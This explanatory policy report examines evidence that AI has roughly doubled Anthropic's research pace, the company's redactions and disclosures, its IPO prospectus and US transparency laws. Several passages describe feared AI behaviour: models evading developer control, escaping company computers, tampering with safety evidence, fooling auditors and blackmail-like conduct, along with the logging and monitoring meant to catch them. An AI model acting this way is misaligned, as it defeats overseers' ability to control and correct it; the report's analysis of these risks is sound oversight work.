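METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR looked at how quickly scores rose from one model to the next. For example, if a company's scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterward, the acceleration factor would be 19/10, or 1.9.

The points in the example are invented, but the ratio is the one METR found, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic's scores rose about as much in the year to October 2026 as they had in the previous two years.

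The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. In an earlier system card (the technical document a developer publishes with a new model), Anthropic had given an estimate of about 1.7. Adding the latest internal models raised it to 1.9.

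Other ways of analysing the evidence give quite different answers:

| Acceleration factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main estimate from Anthropic's benchmark scores |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The range when METR analyses the benchmarks in other ways |
| 1.4 | The estimate when METR includes models from other developers |
| About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement, after seeing all the evidence |

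A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is if the method is right, and here there are large doubts about the method. A speed-up of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 would mean that Anthropic was making almost three years of progress in one.

METR's overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions that members of the team disagreed, but METR still thought a doubling in speed was most likely. This estimate is a judgement by people who saw more than they could publish, and the calculation from benchmark scores was only one of the things they considered. It is the best estimate available, but no one can measure the speed-up precisely enough for a policy that takes effect at exactly 2.0.

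### How much of it is due to AI

METR, which had figures for training compute in many areas of research, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic does use more computing power than it used to, but its training compute was already growing before October 2025, so the old rate of progress includes the effect of that growth. Training compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster than before.

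Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also speed up progress. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted so long. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. It tentatively estimates that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

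The 80% is AI's share of the speed-up, not of all progress. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, and without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate.

This estimate of AI's share of the acceleration is harder to check than the 1.9 figure, which anyone with the benchmark scores could reproduce by comparing the rates again. To attribute the acceleration to AI, METR had to rule out other causes and weigh what staff told it, and Anthropic removed most of that reasoning from the public version. If METR overlooked another cause, its estimate would be too high. Readers can reasonably accept that AI caused much of the acceleration without relying heavily on the exact share.

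Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mostly by assisting people and much less by working alone. In Ball's terms, this is weak recursion. But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, so that term may describe Anthropic less well in a year.

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It considered the supply of data, the scope for better algorithms, and computing power for training and experiments. Economists who model the feedback loop disagree about these limits, so METR's evidence on them could be more valuable than another estimate of the current pace. But Anthropic redacted the analysis, as Mowshowitz points out. METR is also not confident in its conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

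### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear goals and checkable answers. Models may be improving much faster on these than on work with vague goals, such as deciding which research programme should get a company's chips. Developers can also train models directly on tasks with checkable answers, so benchmark scores could rise faster than general ability.

The objection limits what METR's figure means, but a model that improves only at well-specified tasks could still help to build its successor. A lot of AI research consists of such tasks, including making training code run faster. In Anthropic's recurring test of that skill, the speed-up that models achieved rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Better tests may not arrive soon enough to settle the matter. In an update on 20 November, METR reported that the capabilities models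 use in AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. An acceleration factor can be high because a company is moving unusually fast now or because it moved unusually slowly before. The lower figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, makes the second explanation plausible. Anthropic may have lagged behind its rivals before October 2025 and been catching up since, in which case some of its acceleration would be new for Anthropic but not for the industry. Anthropic may also have sped up more than the others have. Similar assessments of OpenAI and Google would help to show which explanation is right.

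The baseline could also be wrong in the other direction. AI was already helping a little with research by 2025. If it helped enough to matter, research in the reference period was faster than it would have been without AI, so comparing today's pace with that period's understates AI's effect.

Ball's objection about the computing power that companies use to run their models is harder to dismiss, because METR's confident statement covers only training compute. With more of it, a company can put more AI agents to work on research and let each think for longer. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely estimates that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much computing power with their own models as ordinary customers do.

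In that case, the acceleration would still be real and caused by AI, but, as Ball says, the cost of running agents would limit how long it could continue. A gain from better models at the same cost would not have that limit. METR saw how Anthropic's spending on agents had changed over time. Even a rough version of that figure would be one of the most useful things a regulator could ask for.

### Twelve times as productive, but only twice as fast

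Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had claimed about half that with Claude Mythos 5. The Indian Express says the numbers came from interviews and informal Slack polls. These estimates seem hard to reconcile with a pace of progress that has only doubled.

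Both could be true if AI speeds up only part of the work. Imagine a research project that used to take 100 days, and suppose AI makes 55 of those days' work go 12 times as fast. Those 55 days shrink to about 4.6. The other 45 stay as they were, perhaps because the team is waiting for a training run or arguing about what to try next. The project now takes 49.6 days, so the overall speed-up is

1/(0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0

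This is Amdahl's law with invented numbers, and it is not METR's model. The 55% comes from working backwards to an answer near 2, so it is no evidence about how Anthropic's staff spend their time. But the formula does show which number deserves attention:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if AI does it 6 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
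| 75% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 5.7 | 10.0 |

In the top row of the table, AI's speed-up on the tasks it helps with doubles from sixfold to twelvefold, as it did in the staff's own reports, but the overall pace hardly changes. Even instant help would add little. The share of work that AI helps with matters much more. If AI stayed at 12 times as fast but helped with 90% of the work, the overall gain would almost triple. Staff could therefore report larger gains every year with little effect on progress, or the same gain every year while progress accelerated sharply. Chan, Padarath and colleagues want companies to record how researchers spend their time, which would help to distinguish these cases.

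There are simpler explanations as well. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or think mainly of the tasks it does best. AI also makes it easy to do things that were not worth the effort before. Someone who used to draw one chart might now draw twelve, but the extra eleven may add very little to the research.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain more strictly. It compares Anthropic's current arrangement with one in which the company has no AI assistance but every technical employee can do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in each hour. If AI makes staff four times as productive, the company should be indifferent between the two. The post describes it as very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. A twelvefold gain is a much stronger claim, and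 a Slack poll is poor evidence for it.

METR also treats the poll as weak evidence, saying that the self-reports are consistent with a doubling but hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its previous Risk Report, a document in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey had problems with its sample size and with the wording and detail of its questions. In earlier research, METR had also found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

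### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it. METR published its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence and the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

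Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, defended the redactions at greater length in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that an account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about.

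The argument has some force, because if one training method had caused much of the acceleration, a report describing it would help every competitor copy it. However, the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and no outsider can tell which reason explains a particular deletion. Neither reason would prevent Anthropic from giving the full 100-page report in confidence to a government agency with suitable security.

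The evidence is also difficult to interpret. METR was able to check Anthropic's claims, but it says that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have read it differently, but they cannot see it, so almost nobody can check METR's conclusions. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

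McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it had complete independence in reaching them. The published findings support him on independence, because they were awkward for a company about to sell shares while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic chose the evaluator and decided what it could see and publish. Another developer could simply decline to invite anyone. (The project was separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has since promised to admit.)

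### The factor of two in the August Risk Report

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written privately. Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering February to July 2026, on 14 August. The company rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before. One reason is that its best tests had become too easy for the models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's reading of the 186-page report.

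*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" with two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research is responsible, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. By the time it reaches the threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity within its own AI development.

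According to the public version of the Risk Report, AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

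The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic had reasons to think the true figure was lower. But members of the public would probably have concluded that the company was comfortably below its threshold, while anyone reading the private version would have seen that it might already have crossed it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

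This is a more serious problem than the redaction of technical details. Anthropic could have told the public that it might already have exceeded a factor of two without revealing how it trains its models. That information would probably not have helped a competitor, and it bore directly on whether the company's stricter safety measures were due.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

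Cotra, who works at METR, went further and argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold by the autumn. This was her personal view, and she had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Anthropic later found that it had met the threshold.

METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed. By then Anthropic had finished training Model 3 and Model 4. If the company was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in about 32.

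## Securities law: Anthropic's share prospectus

Three days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic told potential investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold in its safety policy. On 10 November, it said there that it had met the threshold. American laws from the 1930s, which are unrelated to AI, govern the prospectus, a document that describes what investors would be buying.

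### How the warning changed

To sell shares to the American public for the first time, a company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part of the statement is the prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft confidentially, which let SEC staff review it before the public saw it. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company using this procedure must publish the filing and every confidential draft at least 15 days before its road show, the tour to pitch the shares to investors. Anthropic published the filing on 26 October. It could not sell any shares until the registration took effect, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO*, and it amended the prospectus twice in the meantime.

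*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traced how the passage on acceleration changed. Between the two amendments, Anthropic published the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic told readers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | First public prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it had missed an acceleration in the past until afterwards |
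| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | It did not consider that this model had met the threshold, but it was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress |

The first amendment also covered human control. Anthropic did not currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It was considering changing its safety policy to keep people in control of that work. Ball wants a similar rule in law, but Anthropic would write this one itself and could later change it.

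Zinner found no separate announcement of the 10 November finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August Risk Report. Someone who followed only the company's safety publications would have read on 9 November that its newest model had not met the threshold, but would have missed the more important finding the next day.

### The exact threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

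The second is the "dramatic acceleration" described in the previous section, a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in substantial part to automated research or engineering. To qualify under the policy, the rate Anthropic observes or expects must be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

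The policy illustrates the doubling with an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a company moving at double the rate would have to achieve 81-fold in one year. In general, if the yearly gain was *B* in the reference period and is *E* now,

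acceleration factor = log *E* / log *B*

A yearly gain of 27-fold is three times as large as one of 9-fold, but it gives a factor of only 1.5.

### How the newest model could fall short

The system card covered one model, while the prospectus covered the company's whole research programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability scores used to rise by 10 points a year. With every model up to Mythos 5.2 included, they rise by 18, and Anthropic's forecast for its next few models raises that to 22. The company could truthfully write on 9 November that its newest model had not taken it past 20 points a year, and on 10 November that it expected to pass 20, which is enough under the policy.

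Mythos 5.2 did not meet the other test either. Anthropic judged that it did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff, the same conclusion it had reached about Claude Opus 5 in July. The judgement on Mythos 5.2 also covers Claude Fable 5.2, the version anyone can use, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

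In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes the system card's finding under a heading that accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers. The two documents don't contradict each other, but a system card is a poor place to assess acceleration because a single model has no rate of progress. A company could release ten models, find each time that the latest one had not crossed the threshold, and still be progressing twice as fast by the end. Readers needed information about overall trends, and Anthropic said in the card that it would soon publish more about them.

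Counting expectations makes the threshold more useful as a warning. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after a company has done the research and trained the models, so waiting for proof would mean tightening safety measures late.

But expectations are also harder to check than a rate, which METR could at least recalculate from past scores. The finding of 10 November depends on forecasts, and METR says Anthropic's redactions kept forecasts for future models out of its public report. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models are involved, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Readers therefore cannot tell how far the company has passed its own threshold or how confident it is in that finding.

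### What the policy asks for next

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security, aimed at the world's best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems (the policy calls this an "eyes on everything" state);
- test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings and partly by having testers try to fool the company's own auditing methods;
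- get better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them;
- publish its progress in Risk Reports, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

These measures mostly protect the models and keep track of what is happening inside the company. None of them limits how fast research may go. The logging plan addresses a danger Anthropic describes in the prospectus, that it may lose sight of some of its own processes until no person or group can understand and control them. Lermen's objection about the amount of material also applies to the plan, because AI would have to read most of the logs.

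Anthropic had already done some of this work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it completed its bug-bounty goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The comparison covered its safeguards against biological weapons, whereas the policy refers to safeguards in general.

The policy also has a second, stricter list for the whole industry. A developer at this threshold should make a strong case that even employees with the most access, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models have not picked up dangerous goals in training, and consider that AI systems may have tampered with the evidence, since by then they may be doing much of the research behind the safety case.

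These are much closer to what a worried regulator would want, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. Some of its commitments apply if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It argues that if a careful company paused while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but the strictest part of the policy then depends on companies that have no duty to follow it.

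By 12 November, a week before it became a public company, Anthropic had said only that it was still assessing the data and its implications, and that more reports would follow.

### Why a prospectus brings this out

SEC rules require a prospectus to describe the material risks of buying the shares. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company, so a company can't leave out a serious risk just because it is uncertain.

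Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over their losses if the registration statement contained an important falsehood when it took effect, or left out a fact whose absence made the rest misleading. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can generally avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a reason to question the company closely. Anthropic had 22 banks on the offering, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*, and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

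These rules fit the changes in the passage well. Courts have allowed investors to sue companies that describe a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2023, for example, a federal appeals court let a suit proceed against Facebook over filings that presented the misuse of users' data as a possibility after it had already happened. Anthropic warned in October that it might overlook an acceleration, then admitted in November that it had overlooked one before.

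On 10 November, Anthropic removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The sentence may still have been literally true, because the new finding relied on future models, but readers could easily have concluded that the company had not met the threshold at all. The August Risk Report had a similar problem. Its public version put the speed-up below a factor of two without revealing that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied 1.97. Members of the public who drew the wrong conclusion in August had no comparable right to sue.

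This doesn't prove that securities law caused the disclosure, since Anthropic might have announced the finding anyway. SEC staff may have asked for changes, but National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* cautions that some revisions reflect new developments or the company's own choices. The SEC usually publishes its staff's letters to a company some weeks after the review ends, so the reason may still become public. The filing at least gave Anthropic a strong reason to state the finding clearly on a date it might not have chosen.

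The information also reached many people who weren't investors. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball says the first amendment to the prospectus and METR's study together set off the online reaction he was answering.

As a listed company, Anthropic must now file an annual report, shorter reports during the year, and prompt notices of certain major events. The annual report includes an update on risks, so the company will have to address the subject again in early 2027. The major events include a serious cybersecurity incident, but none is about crossing a safety threshold. Nasdaq, where the shares trade, also expects companies to promptly announce news likely to move their share price. Whether the public hears about the next acceleration in AI research could therefore depend on whether it matters to investors.

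### What investors need and what the public needs

Investors and the public can judge the same fact very differently. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An investor could have read the news of 10 November as a sign that the plan was working. Under securities law, a danger to the public would matter mainly to the extent that it could cost the company money, for example through lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers.

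The right to sue has the same limitation. The shares were offered at $83 and opened on 19 November at $111.50. Even if the prospectus had been misleading about safety, an investor who was 34% ahead would have had no loss to recover. A member of the public without shares could not sue under Section 11.

Securities law also applies to companies unevenly. A developer that never sells shares to the public never has to publish a prospectus, although fraud law still covers private sales. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, so it may eventually have to make similar disclosures. Google's parent, Alphabet, has been listed for years, but it judges what is material against its whole business, so it could probably disclose less about a speed-up in one research division. A regulator that relied on prospectuses would learn most about whichever developer happened to be raising money.

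The timing of the prospectus was also a matter of chance. METR thought Anthropic might already have met the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic had submitted its draft to the SEC by then, but the public prospectus was still more than three months away.

Companies' risk disclosures can be very general. Anthropic's prospectus has more than 90 pages of risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Outlook India adds that the company warned of models behaving in ways that resemble blackmail, and of AI-assisted research advancing faster than safety measures. Such broad warnings help protect a company if something goes wrong, but they give officials little to act on. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most AI control problems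 as ordinary.

The rules on financial disclosure are much more exact. National Law Review reports that Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the first public filing, then disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion. The June accounts would generally have been too old to use if the registration had taken effect on or after 13 November without an update. No equivalent rule makes a company replace old measurements of how fast its AI is improving, even when those measurements go out of date faster than its accounts. Such a rule would be more useful to a regulator than additional general warnings.

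A more exact disclosure would still not restrict the research. The SEC can delay a share offering until a company's disclosures are adequate, and it can sue a company for misleading investors, but it has no authority to decide whether an experiment is safe. A company could accurately disclose that AI now designed its new models and that nobody understood how, and it would have met the requirements of securities law on that point.

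The new shareholders don't have much power over the company either. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to look after the company's public mission, elects four of the seven directors through another special share. This arrangement could protect safety work from shareholders who want faster growth, but shareholders alarmed by the prospectus can do little except sell.

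Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the founders, in their letter to investors, accept that safe development may require a slower pace, especially when AI is itself speeding up progress. On the day of the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Mowshowitz had read the October prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

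Amodei's promise will be expensive to keep, because Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments within 12 months, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. The promise would also be hard to enforce in court, since judges often treat such broad assurances as too vague to mislead a reasonable investor. Amodei gave no rate of progress at which Anthropic would slow down.

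## Transparency laws: California, New York and the European Union

California can fine a large AI company for breaking its published safety policy, even if no investor has lost money and the company has never sold shares to the public. A very similar law takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from AI companies, test their models and fine them since August 2026. None of these laws requires a company to report how much AI has sped up its research, and all of them are weaker when a company does not release a model.

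### Whom the state laws cover

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before signing SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten version shares much of the California act's wording.

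*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, contains the full text of SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York uses the same thresholds.

The computing threshold could go out of date quickly if automated research succeeds. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, then in two years training a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today would take about a ninth as many, putting it below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

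### What companies must publish and report

Under SB 53, a large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, and three of them bear directly on automated AI research:

- reviewing the risks and safeguards before the company uses a model extensively inside the company;
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from theft or tampering;
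- managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The company decides what to promise on each subject. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

Each time it releases a model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part in them. Releasing a model means making it available to a third party, so a model that only the company's staff and AI agents use needs no public report, however much research it does. The unreleased models that raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9 would not have needed a report at that stage.

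Instead, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

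Confidentiality lets a company tell the state things that it would hide from competitors. But the company's staff still choose what to assess and what to put in the summary, and SB 53 does not expressly give the office power to demand the full assessment.

New York closes some of these gaps. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to send the summaries to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and to get that office's agreement to report on a different schedule. The office may pass the summaries on to other government bodies. California's law provides for sharing incident and whistleblower reports but does not mention the internal-use summaries. Large developers must also register with the New York office, name their main owners and pay the office's costs.

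The New York office can write rules, and under the law it may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Without a new statute, it could try to require companies to report an acceleration factor or list the high-stakes research decisions in which AI takes part. But the law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company might avoid it by keeping a research model on computers outside the state and away from its New York staff.

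### How "catastrophic risk" applies to research

Both state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
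- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

A doubling in the pace of research does not by itself meet the definition of a catastrophic risk. An AI system's escape from the company's computers, which Chan and colleagues fear, could meet it. The gradual loss of understanding that Anthropic described to investors fits the definition poorly because it may not involve a single incident. A company would have to report such a loss to the state only if it had assessed the loss as a path to one of the incidents above.

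The laws can still apply to the speed of research indirectly, through a company's own promises. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. One way a model can reach this level is by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of going from o1 to o3 in four weeks. At that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. While this promise remains in the published framework, breaking it could violate SB 53.

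This may be the closest thing in the United States to a legal speed limit on automated research, but it is weak. The limit is a fivefold speed-up, far above the roughly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, although the two measures differ. OpenAI does not have to report how close it is to that limit, and it can rewrite the clause if it publishes the change and its reasons. A court might also have to decide whether a promise about research speed is part of a framework for catastrophic risk.

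A company can also keep its stricter promises out of the framework that the state enforces. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would comply with SB 53 through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and that its RSP would stay voluntary. Anthropic would therefore not automatically break the law if it failed to do what the RSP requires after an acceleration.

### Whistleblowers and fines

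If a company leaves a danger out of its summary, an employee may be the only person able to report it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

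This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices that nobody is checking the research agents' work would probably not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law protects staff who report violations. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

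Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53's penalty clause, for up to $1 million per violation. The bill originally allowed $10 million. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its share sale, so the publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt a company more than the fine.

Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company is following its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An attorney general would find it hard to challenge Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2", because the statement was about speed, it concerned a voluntary policy, and Anthropic had reasons to believe it.

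### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described it as the company's first model to be "instrumental in creating itself". Researchers had used the model to monitor and debug its own training run.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex below "High", the lower of its two levels for self-improvement. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) equates that level with a capable mid-career research engineer. On one test of 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor. A High rating would have required only tighter security.

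The dispute was about cybersecurity. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated a model as High in that category for the first time. At that level, its framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place and had therefore broken SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The disputed clause covers models used inside the company, so it matters for automated research even though the argument was about a product release.

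OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

The wording offers some support for both readings. The framework is a table, with the danger in one column and the required safeguards in the next. The description of the danger includes the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the list of safeguards contains no such condition. Someone who reads the list by itself would agree with the Midas Project, while someone who reads the safeguards as a response to the danger beside them could agree with OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, had read the clause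 much as the Midas Project later did, but added the word "probably". OpenAI therefore did not simply invent the ambiguity afterwards as an excuse, though Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that he saw none.

OpenAI's claim about autonomy is less well supported. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. In the same card, it interpreted the model's success at multi-step cyberattacks as a sign of improved long-range autonomy. Testers at CAISI also saw the model continue to make progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. Because OpenAI had not yet determined the threshold, this evidence does not prove that the model had crossed it, but outsiders also could not confirm that the model was safely below it.

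The correct reading matters because OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use was not good enough for a formal report on those safeguards. It monitored use only after the fact, so it could not stop a model from doing harm. If the Midas Project read the clause correctly, OpenAI probably did not comply with it.

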